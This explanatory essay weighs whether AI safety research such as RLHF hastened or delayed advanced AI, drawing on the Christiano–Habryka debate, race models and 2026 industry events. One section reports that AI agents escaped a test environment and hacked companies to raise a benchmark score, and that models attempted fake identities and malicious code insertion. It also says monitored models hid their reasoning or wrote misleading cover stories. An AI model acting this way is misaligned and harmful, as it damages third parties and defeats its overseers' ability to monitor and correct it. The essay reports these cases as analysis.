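The first products were the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI's alignment team made from GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, so it often failed to do what a user asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the team changed this in three steps. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

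Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The large version of InstructGPT beat GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. Its two training stages took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in alignment was at that point more cost-effective than training larger models.

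This is about as clear an overlap between safety and commercial value as any, but it doesn't mean that RLHF was equivalent to a hundredfold increase in size for every purpose. InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training back in. The gain was mainly that the model's existing abilities became easier to use. Some of it came from the first step, imitation of written answers, which involves no reinforcement learning.

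OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained with RLHF, at the end of November 2022. It had an estimated 100 million users by January, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023), and a $10 billion deal with Microsoft was bringing the technology into Office and Bing.

### Did RLHF make ChatGPT succeed?

In January 2023 Christiano defended his work on RLHF against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. Habryka replied that he found this very confusing so soon after ChatGPT's success, since RLHF was "approximately the only difference from GPT-3". He guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to around $10 billion of additional investment in capabilities, because it had raised OpenAI's value and started a race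 between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF.

Habryka was wrong to name only one difference, because OpenAI also built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a stronger base model that finished training in early 2022. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because of three other factors: it talked directly to users as an assistant, anybody could easily try it, and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. In his view, OpenAI would have been about as successful if it had trained the model to imitate good conversations.

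Two models that OpenAI sold to developers allow a rough comparison of training methods, since both were built on the GPT-3.5 base. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested 003 was a real but modest improvement over 002. One commenter who used the models most days noticed a large improvement from GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another got poor results from 002 in small-scale Turing tests and found ChatGPT far better at dialogue on the day it came out.

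At best, this comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the older model had already learned from human ratings of its own outputs, which some people count as a form of RLHF. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models.

Better evidence came in 2024, when John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that somebody with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close" to ChatGPT by imitation alone. He thought one round of training on human-written answers would probably not have been enough. People would have had to edit the model's outputs and retrain it several times, which he said looks a bit more like reinforcement learning. He also said that a chat interface on the RLHF-trained model OpenAI released shortly before ChatGPT would have come fairly close. Schulman's account supports Christiano about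 reinforcement learning itself, but gives less support to the idea that OpenAI could have done without repeated human feedback.

Habryka found new evidence for his side a few weeks into the exchange. Microsoft had launched a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that became notorious for its aggressive replies to users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method had produced an "economically unviable" product, and RLHF had determined whether a company could sell its chatbot.

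Other commenters doubted that Sydney was a fair test. One thought that Microsoft had trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, which also had no RLHF, did not. Sydney could also search the web, and some users were planting pages for it to find. Habryka accepted that poor data might explain the problem, but he was sceptical and offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more imitation and no RLHF, it would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT.

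The most useful suggestion was a commenter's guess that RLHF is only a little better than imitation at producing good answers but considerably better at preventing bad ones. Companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely by its worst answers. If the guess is right, it would explain how RLHF could have mattered commercially, as Habryka believes, even though the difference between the two GPT-3.5 models is modest. It would also make RLHF an example of safety work that removes a reason to wait. But the Sydney episode is weak evidence for this explanation, because using it as evidence requires guessing how Microsoft trained one model.

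### Would others have built it anyway?

Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, Christiano's work brought AGI forward only if other people would have taken longer to develop the method. Habryka said that OpenAI took a year and a half to get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, and that no other capability-focused company set up RLHF in that time. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his point. He excluded Anthropic, which had set up RLHF, because many of the same people worked there.

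Christiano replied that somebody was always going to do RLHF, and his team had done it before it mattered commercially. He thought Schulman would have done it or something equally good, since Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and would probably have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing a barrier to commercial use. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

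Schulman's account fits Christiano's fairly well. He told Patel that GPT-3 made him change direction, and that his earlier work on answering questions with web searches had led naturally to a chatbot. Google was also working on chatbots, although Schulman considered them more suited to entertainment than practical work. The idea behind RLHF was older. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings and rankings, and describe their main contribution as scaling it up to modern neural networks.

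Somebody would probably have built RLHF within a few years, then, but even a year's delay could matter. Habryka also remembered Christiano and others saying, before ChatGPT, that RLHF was unlikely to be a commercial bottleneck because capability researchers would otherwise already have been working on it, though he admitted he might be misremembering. If he is right, this is a reason not to rely on that argument for other safety techniques, since companies can overlook a valuable method for years.

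Replaceability also reduces the benefits of the research. One commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters a lot and is the main effect of most science. But timing matters for the harm too. If his team brought RLHF forward by a year, safety researchers got an extra year to study its weaknesses and companies got an extra year to profit from it.

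### From 10 billion dollars to weeks

Christiano at first found the figure of $10 billion "totally unreasonable", so Habryka explained where it came from. He guessed that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including internal spending at companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought this varied by about 50 percent from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off. By his estimate, then, $50 billion to $125 billion depended on products. ChatGPT was by far the most successful AI product in years, and it needed to account for only 8 to 20 percent of that amount to reach $10 billion.

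Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he accepted an increase of $10 billion, or 2 to 5 percent. He estimated that this increase would bring AGI forward by 1 to 2 weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated that the ChatGPT release brought AGI forward by 1 to 4 weeks overall, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

| Assumption | Christiano | Habryka |
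|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | About $10 billion, or 2–5% | About $10 billion, or 2–5% |
| Effect of each extra dollar compared with average AI investment | No adjustment stated | 3–5 times as large |
| Competition between companies | Some further acceleration | A small chance of a very large effect |
| AGI arrives earlier by | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Most of the gap comes from Habryka's multiplier of three to five. He reasoned that much of the new money would go directly towards AGI, whereas most AI investment goes to ordinary applications. He had previously guessed, though he was hugely uncertain, that a dollar spent on applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate comes from the chance of a much fiercer race and his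 belief that the extra investment would lead to further investment.

If the pace of progress responds to investment with an elasticity of one half, the value Gan assumes for research compute, a 2 to 5 percent increase in investment raises the pace by 1 to 2.5 percent. This saves between half a week and 1.3 weeks for each year of the increase, which is close to Christiano's figure. With Habryka's multiplier, the $10 billion counts as $30 billion to $50 billion, or 6 to 25 percent of the total, and saves about 1.5 to 6 weeks a year. To save 8 to 16 weeks, the increase has to last for several years or set off something larger.

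The multiplier also partly reflects a disagreement about what to count as AI investment. One commenter thought Habryka's total was inflated and guessed that the major companies would together invest about $50 billion in 2023. If only that $50 billion matters for AGI, an extra $10 billion is a 20 percent increase, which saves about five weeks a year under the same elasticity without any multiplier. Applying the multiplier to this narrower total would count the same consideration twice.

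Neither estimate explicitly accounts for what would have happened without the release. Christiano thought the public would have discovered how good language models were sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out, and suggested asking how much sooner the investment came as a result of the release. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If the extra money came in at $10 billion a year and would otherwise have started in March, ChatGPT's release added only about $3 billion. But this assumes GPT-4 would have caused as much excitement without ChatGPT, which nobody can check.

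### How much credit or blame belongs to safety research?

Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks and Habryka's of 8 to 16 weeks are for the ChatGPT release, so they are a poor measure of RLHF research's effect. Habryka believes RLHF deserves at least half the credit, which would make its share at least 4 to 8 weeks. RLHF's share would be a fraction of Christiano's estimate if, as he believes, imitation would have worked nearly as well.

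Christiano later gave a much smaller estimate for his own part, guessing that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. He still thought this probably put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI the most.

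These estimates are not shares of a fixed total, because the variances of independent causes add up to the total variance, but their typical effects can add up to far more than the typical variation. If AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, there is room for 100 independent causes that each typically move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Christiano initially objected that if Habryka gave ChatGPT so much credit, then OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and every other major cause would deserve similar credit, and together they would explain far more than all of the variation in investment. He later pointed out that this objection wrongly added up effects instead of variances.

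Counterfactual effects can also overlap. Another commenter noted that if two founders start a company that neither would have started alone, each has a counterfactual effect equal to the whole company. Similarly, ChatGPT may have needed a stronger base model, human feedback and a free chat interface. If so, removing any one of them would have prevented most of its impact. A modeller who estimates the effects of several safety projects separately and adds them up could therefore count the same acceleration many times.

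People can also mistake other AI research for safety research. One commenter in the exchange believed that OpenAI had developed its GPT models as an alignment strategy. Christiano pointed out that researchers at Google invented the transformer, the network design that the models use, and that Alec Radford developed the training method at OpenAI. Neither project was connected to alignment, he said. The commenter checked and agreed.

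An earlier AI boom does not necessarily bring AGI forward by the same amount. Christiano argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more abruptly when they discovered their mistake. He expected this later surge in investment to cancel most of the delay. If he is right, several weeks of acceleration in 2023 might bring AGI forward by only a week or two. But he gave no calculation, and some of the investment that follows a boom, such as new data centres, also speeds up later progress.

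RLHF probably brought AGI forward by a few days to a few weeks. Habryka's higher figures are possible but require both a large multiplier and a lasting race. Decisions to build and release powerful models seem to have had larger effects, and safety-minded people sometimes made those decisions. Christiano thought the best argument that the safety community had done harm was its members' involvement in training language models, rather than their work on RLHF. Anthropic had a version of Claude in private testing before ChatGPT came out, according to henryaj, and it did not set off a boom like ChatGPT's. A model of safety spending should therefore treat a grant for research on human feedback differently from money that helps to start an AI company, even if the recipients have the same motives.

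## Can safety research delay advanced AI, and do rivals undo the delay?

Safety work can also delay advanced AI by diverting people and chips, slowing training and release, or turning up alarming evidence. Some funders pay for delay directly. But if one company slows down, its competitors may carry on.

### Diverted people and compute

Moving people or chips to safety research delays AGI only if they would otherwise have gone to capability research. A researcher who takes a safety grant slows progress a little if they would otherwise have joined a capability team, but not if they would have studied something unrelated. If a developer gives its safety team chips that would have served customers, capability research slows only later, and only if the lost revenue shrinks the next budget.

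The delay from diverting compute to safety research is fairly easy to estimate for a single company. Safety received about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in the sample week in July 2026. If capability research had received that share too, it would have had 6.4 percent more compute and, with a research elasticity of one half, would have progressed about 3 percent faster. On these assumptions, safety work delays the company's progress by about 11 days a year.

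### Requirements that slow training and release

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The delay was short. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by 1 September, about three weeks after the delay became public, OpenAI was promising a broad release soon, with the strongest hacking capabilities limited at first to trusted testers. We can attribute the delay to safety work fairly confidently, because OpenAI needed tests for dangerous capabilities, and a threshold to compare the results with, before it could act on them.

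A late release probably delays AGI by less than it delays the product, since the company's own researchers can keep using the model. Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff relied heavily on an unreleased system, Model 2, for coding and generating data. The company called Model 2 an exploratory version that it never meant to release, so this was not an example of restraint, but it shows that an unreleased model can speed up research. A company that holds a model back mainly loses revenue and customer data.

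Delays to training affect the arrival date more directly. Anthropic told Axios that it delayed pre-training for one recent model to improve security. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

### Findings that alarm people

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute documented another 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own tests. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project,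 according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called such behaviour a "warning shot". Statements like this do not slow development by themselves, but they may make binding rules more likely.

The institute's 19 cases clearly came from public spending on safety. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to credit to safety research, because it was an accident during a test and the victims might have discovered it without help from safety researchers. Earlier research on AI systems that cheat to raise their scores probably helped people see the break-in as a warning rather than an ordinary software fault, but nobody has measured how much difference that made.

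Concern inside Anthropic and OpenAI had grown by November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who say many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

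OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Neither reply commits the company to a delay of any particular length.

Safety research seems to have caused part of this concern. According to Mills' sources, researchers who monitor the models' written reasoning have found that the most advanced ones sometimes hide it or write a misleading cover story. Without that monitoring, staff would have less reason to distrust the models. But the same sources say that the models' sudden gains in mathematics, science and hacking also shocked researchers. Those gains came from capability work, so they would have caused some alarm even without safety research.

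A company that restricted its models to internal use might not delay AGI at all. It would lose revenue, but its researchers could use the chips that would have served customers. Progress could even speed up until the money ran short.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

The clearest public attempt to make a slowdown possible is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of frontier AI companies published on 28 July 2026. They ask the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argue that society may need the option to buy time, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 2026).

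A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August the list had 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The signers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and elsewhere, and included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

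Safety grants do not account for all of this. The signers already worked at AI companies, and the statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement and cited the break-ins as evidence that AI needs mandatory rules. Philanthropy may have helped earlier by paying for some signers' training or for research that persuaded them.

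The statement will delay AGI only if governments build the tools and then use them. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. It is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

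### When one company slows down

Suppose the leading company is L months ahead of its nearest rival and slows down by D months. If the rival carries on exactly as before, the date at which somebody reaches AGI slips by the smaller of the two:

slip = min(D, L)

A leader that is four months ahead of its rival and slows down by three months delays AGI by three months and stays one month ahead. If it slows down by six months, AGI arrives only four months later, because the rival builds it first.

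However, slowing the leader may also slow its rivals, because followers often learn from the leader's published methods, train on its models' outputs (distillation) or steal its algorithms. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow Chinese companies because they would have less to distil and steal. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly argues that AI knowledge leaks so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up competitors.

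If the follower loses c months for every month the leader loses, the slip becomes min(D, L + c·D). With a four-month lead and c = 0.5, the leader can lose up to eight months, rather than four, before the follower overtakes it. If the follower depended on the leader for everything, c would be 1 and the slip would equal the leader's full delay.

But c could also be negative, since customers, staff and investors may leave a cautious company for its rivals. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over safety limits, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. A follower that gains business this way can fund faster development.

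People also seem to become less careful when their opponents do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified race game were much more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Similarly, after resigning from Anthropic, a researcher named Marks said publicly that AI companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026).

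### Do reckless developers take the lead?

A more worrying possibility is that safety research slows only the developers who take it seriously. If researchers show that a safeguard is necessary, and it slows development, careful developers might adopt it while reckless ones do not. The reckless developers could then overtake the careful ones, and their lead could grow because a better model attracts more investment and does more of the work of building its successor.

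If a careful developer is three months ahead and adopts safeguards that slow it down by 10 percent, it loses 1.2 months of its lead in a year and all of it in two and a half years. After that, the safeguards no longer delay AGI, and the first company to build it will be one that rejected them. If AGI is a year away, the careful developer still builds it first. Competition from rivals therefore matters most if timelines are long, safeguards slow development a lot or leads are small.

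It also assumes we can tell in advance who will be careful. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed down Astra. Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious of the two in public, said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) described this as a reversal of their usual roles.

The argument is much weaker against research that makes safeguards cheap, because even a reckless developer may adopt a method that costs almost nothing. It also fails if a government requires every developer to use the safeguard. It is strongest against a funder who pays researchers to demonstrate the need for costly precautions but does nothing to get them enforced.

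### What race models add

The simple rule takes the rival's response as given, whereas in formal race models each developer chooses its own speed, knowing that the others are choosing too.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical labs in the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts. Each lab chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety, and the rest is used to serve customers. Finishing sooner improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

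A lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the catastrophe hazard, added up over the whole period, by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Gan sets the number of labs, N, at 3 and the monthly discount rate, r, at 0.25 percent. κ, which measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, is set at 0.075, and π, the prize's share of the industry's final value, at 0.5. These values give a threshold of about 0.083. If the labs had to choose one common speed, the threshold would be r alone, or 0.0025, because no lab could gain on the others and together they would take into account all the danger they create.

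The probabilities and research shares in the table come from Gan. Where he does not state the time, it is calculated from his formula for arrival dates: 2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83·√(50/x), where T is the number of months and x is the percentage of compute that the fastest lab spends on capability research.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Months until the first lab finishes | Chance of catastrophe |
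|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One lab holds back and two respond | 0.06% at one, 35% at the others | 20 | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Labs race with safety research 25% more productive | 61% | 17 | 66% |
| Labs race but must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 16 | 54% |

When one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the frontier is delayed by only two months. The simple rule predicts no delay, because the labs start level and L is zero. The other two labs slow down a little because each is now more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. But if the prize is less than three times what each lab keeps regardless, rivals speed up in response to a small act of restraint.

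One lab's restraint achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that the common rule would, which is surprisingly large for a two-month delay. Gan assumes that each of the three labs creates a third of the danger when all go at the same speed, and about four-fifths of the reduction in total hazard comes from the restrained lab creating almost none, rather than from the delay.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 percent risk from an example by the AI Futures Project and chooses κ so that the labs spend half their compute on capability research. The model is therefore not evidence on whether real labs race because of a commercial prize. With a 25 percent risk, a racing lab's threshold falls from 0.083 to 0.017. Below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes the labs race at the assumed speed, so someone who thinks the danger is that small needs a different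 model. The 69 months also depend on labs accepting an almost complete halt to capability research.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and similarly finds that more firms means more speed and more risk. With enough firms, they race even though they expect building AGI to leave them worse off, since a catastrophe would also hit any firm that dropped out. Restraint looks more promising in this model, however, because competitors should slow down too if one company can credibly commit to caution, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026). Gan's calculation suggests that this response might be much too small to match the effect of a common rule.

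### Can companies pace themselves?

Companies might restrain each other without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. A disaster would end both firms' profits.

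If the hazard is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can keep AI capabilities level with safety. At hazard levels in between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

For example, suppose the hazard is constant once capabilities are ahead of safety, and profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race. If safety advances at half of full speed, pacing lowers profit growth by 5 percentage points, so both firms do better by pacing if racing carries a hazard above 5 percent a year. If safety advances at 70 percent of full speed, that threshold falls to 3 percent a year. Faster safety progress therefore reduces the profit growth that firms give up by pacing, but it doesn't guarantee that they will pace, because a firm that expects its rival to race may still do best by racing too.

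Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide its progress for several months can build a large lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) shows the same problem in an earlier model, where a firm that stops can never restart. When firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, neither may ever stop. If they strongly doubt that the rival will behave rationally, they always race until disaster.

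This gives funders a reason to pay for the monitoring tools that the Pacing the Frontier statement asks for. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too. If they meant it, a way to check that others have stopped could delay AGI without changing anyone's views about the danger. But when firms trust each other moderately, better monitoring can backfire by tempting each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

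### Does better safety make developers safer or merely faster?

The effect of safety research on timelines depends largely on whether developers are holding back because they fear a catastrophe. If they are, better safety gives them a reason to go faster. If they are already going as fast as they can, it makes them safer without speeding them up.

Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* shows this in a model with a single lab. Risk compensation means taking more risk because something has become safer, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. The lab chooses a level of capability C after others have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), and the lab values survival at C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The lab's best choice is C = S − k.

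Suppose k is 1 and safety work, S, is 2. The lab chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is 61 percent. If safety work doubles to 4 and the lab leaves C alone, survival rises to 78 percent. But the lab raises C to 3, and survival falls to 47 percent. If k were zero, the lab's response would exactly cancel the benefit of safety work, and survival would stay at 37 percent regardless of safety spending.

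These results depend on the formula for survival and on the lab being free to raise C as far as it likes. One commenter objected that labs were not meaningfully restraining themselves, so there was nothing to compensate for and safety work was simply good. Trammell agreed that labs showed little restraint at the time but thought this could well change as AI became more dangerous. The delays of 2026 suggest that labs have begun to show more restraint, so compensation is probably a bigger concern now than when he wrote.

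Competition can strengthen compensation. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by the research group Modeling Cooperation, describes a race in which companies use up the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough by building riskier systems to beat their rivals. This stops once further performance becomes too expensive, so a large safety improvement can reduce risk even when a small one would not.

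In Gan's model, labs speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels part of the reduction in risk. A 25 percent increase in productivity would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs didn't change speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent, and the first lab finishes about five weeks sooner. Making safety research 25 percent less productive also speeds the labs up, because waiting then achieves too little to be worth the delay.

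The last row of the table needs more caution. When every lab must spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the labs put all the rest into capability research and leave nothing for customers, which they can do only because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoffs. A real company that needs this revenue would have to take some of the safety compute from capability research, which would slow that research down.

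In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms that are already pacing themselves advance AI exactly as fast as safety progresses, so a 10 percent increase in the speed of safety progress makes AI advance 10 percent faster with no added risk. If the same increase leads two racing firms to start pacing themselves, AI advances more slowly. The same research could therefore bring AGI forward or delay it, depending on whether the firms were already pacing themselves or racing.

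Cheaper compute can also increase or reduce safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Doubling both amounts multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ), where α and β are the returns to compute in safety and in performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. With α and β both at 0.5, the odds rise by 19 percent if θ is 0.5 and fall by 16 percent if θ is 1.5. For identical developers, cheaper compute therefore increases safety only if θ is below α/β.

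They also find that subsidising a careful developer can be harmful. A large enough subsidy lets it pull far ahead of its rivals and spend heavily on safety, but a modest one may only intensify the race. Helping a developer usually increases safety if it is much more careful than its rivals, but often reduces safety if it is only somewhat more careful. A donor who wants to give compute to the most responsible company should therefore ask how much more careful that company is than its rivals.

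All these models treat safety research as a way to make AI less dangerous at a given level of capability. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, distinguishes better safety techniques from a greater willingness to give up usefulness for safety, which might mean not training or releasing a model at all. Research that measures how dangerous AI is can instead increase that willingness, if it finds evidence of danger. Such evidence may also bring developers' views closer together, as the commenter on Trammell's post argued. This matters because the developer who sees the least danger is the most likely to press ahead when everyone else is holding back.

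## How large is the effect on timelines?

The effect of capability spillover on the arrival date depends mainly on how many people do safety research and how much each of them accidentally speeds up capabilities. Nobody has measured that speedup, so the existing estimates are judgments. Christiano gave the most explicit one in a 2023 reply to the forum post *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. The post argued that even small accelerations are dangerous, and Christiano answered that the argument needed numbers.

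### Christiano's three factors

Christiano compared the harm that safety researchers do by speeding up capabilities with the good they do by advancing safety. He used three factors:

- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or something similarly bad) as a share of all AI researchers. He guessed 1 to 10 percent, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
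- B is how much these researchers speed up capabilities compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10 percent, assuming they ignore side effects when they choose projects.
- C is how many times worse a month of faster capability progress is than a month of faster safety research is good. He guessed 10.

In one month, safety researchers produce a month of safety research and A × B months of capability research. Each month of capability research does C times as much harm as a month of safety research does good, so the ratio of harm to benefit is A × B × C. If B is 0.1 and C is 10, this ratio is 1 percent when safety researchers are 1 percent of the field (A = 0.01) and 10 percent when they are 10 percent of it (A = 0.1).

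The shift in the arrival date is A × B, because C only describes how bad the shift is. The table shows the results for three values of B, with A between 1 and 10 percent.

| Value of B | AGI arrives earlier, per year of safety research | Harm as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Christiano's guess) | 0.4 to 4 days | 1% to 10% |
| 1 | 4 to 37 days | 10% to 100% |
| 10 | 37 to 365 days | 100% to 1,000% |

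The answer depends on B. Christiano's impression was that other people in the safety community put B at about 1, and often at 10 for alignment work they considered good. He agreed that spillover would be worth thinking about if B were 1 and a major consideration in choosing projects if B were 10.

Christiano also thought his formula overstated the harm, because it treats capability research as the only thing that brings AGI closer. He thought this research accounts for less than 30 percent of total progress, with the rest coming from factors such as growth in compute, experience with products and people learning the field. Multiplying by 0.3 reduces the shift to about one day a year at most when B is 0.1, and the harm to between 0.3 and 3 percent of the benefit. His own estimate of the harm was about 1 percent.

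### A similar estimate from the same person

In another forum debate after the release of ChatGPT, Christiano guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. He guessed that even 10 percent more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3 percent, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends heavily on compute.

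These figures are consistent with the first estimate but don't confirm it, because they come from the same person and rest on nearly the same assumptions. If 10 percent more capability researchers add 3 percent, then a tenth of the field working on safety with a B of 0.1 adds 0.3 percent, which is what the first formula gives after the correction. The ceiling of 1 percent allows a B of up to about one third.

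*My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post about how much AI was speeding up AI research, provides some support for the correction. It estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour and better algorithms also require compute for experiments. This implies that a 1 percent increase in engineering speed makes overall progress 0.3 to 0.4 percent faster, which is close to Christiano's ratio.

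That post's estimate is also a judgment, and similar judgments have recently been too low. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2. AI assistance may have improved faster than people expected. But labour may also matter more than these estimates assume, in which case 0.3 is too low.

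### Do small accelerations compound?

The post that Christiano answered claims that capability progress is roughly exponential for much of its course, so a small gain now becomes a large one later. An alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind replied that this does not follow. Suppose capability C grows exponentially:

dC/dt = k·C

A discovery that multiplies C by 1 + g brings every later milestone forward by ln(1 + g)/k. If capability doubles every year, a 1 percent gain brings AGI forward by about five days, whether the discovery comes one year or ten years beforehand. The timing makes no difference because the absolute gain grows at the same rate as the progress made each day.

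The post's defenders gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which compounds at 20 percent a year and becomes $12.4 billion after ten years. But if total investment starts at $200 billion and grows at the same rate, the extra money stays at 1 percent of the total and keeps investment about 20 days ahead of schedule.

The critic's rule was to ask how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. The rule holds for exponential growth and for any other case where the pace of progress depends only on how capable AI already is. One commenter wondered whether early gains might matter more if growth were hyperbolic, speeding up until it is almost vertical, as it might if AI automates AI research. If capability C follows dC/dt = k·C², a 1 percent gain in C saves about 36 days when the explosion is ten years away and about four days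 when it is one year away. Early gains do save more time, but only because the field is slower then and would have taken longer to match them.

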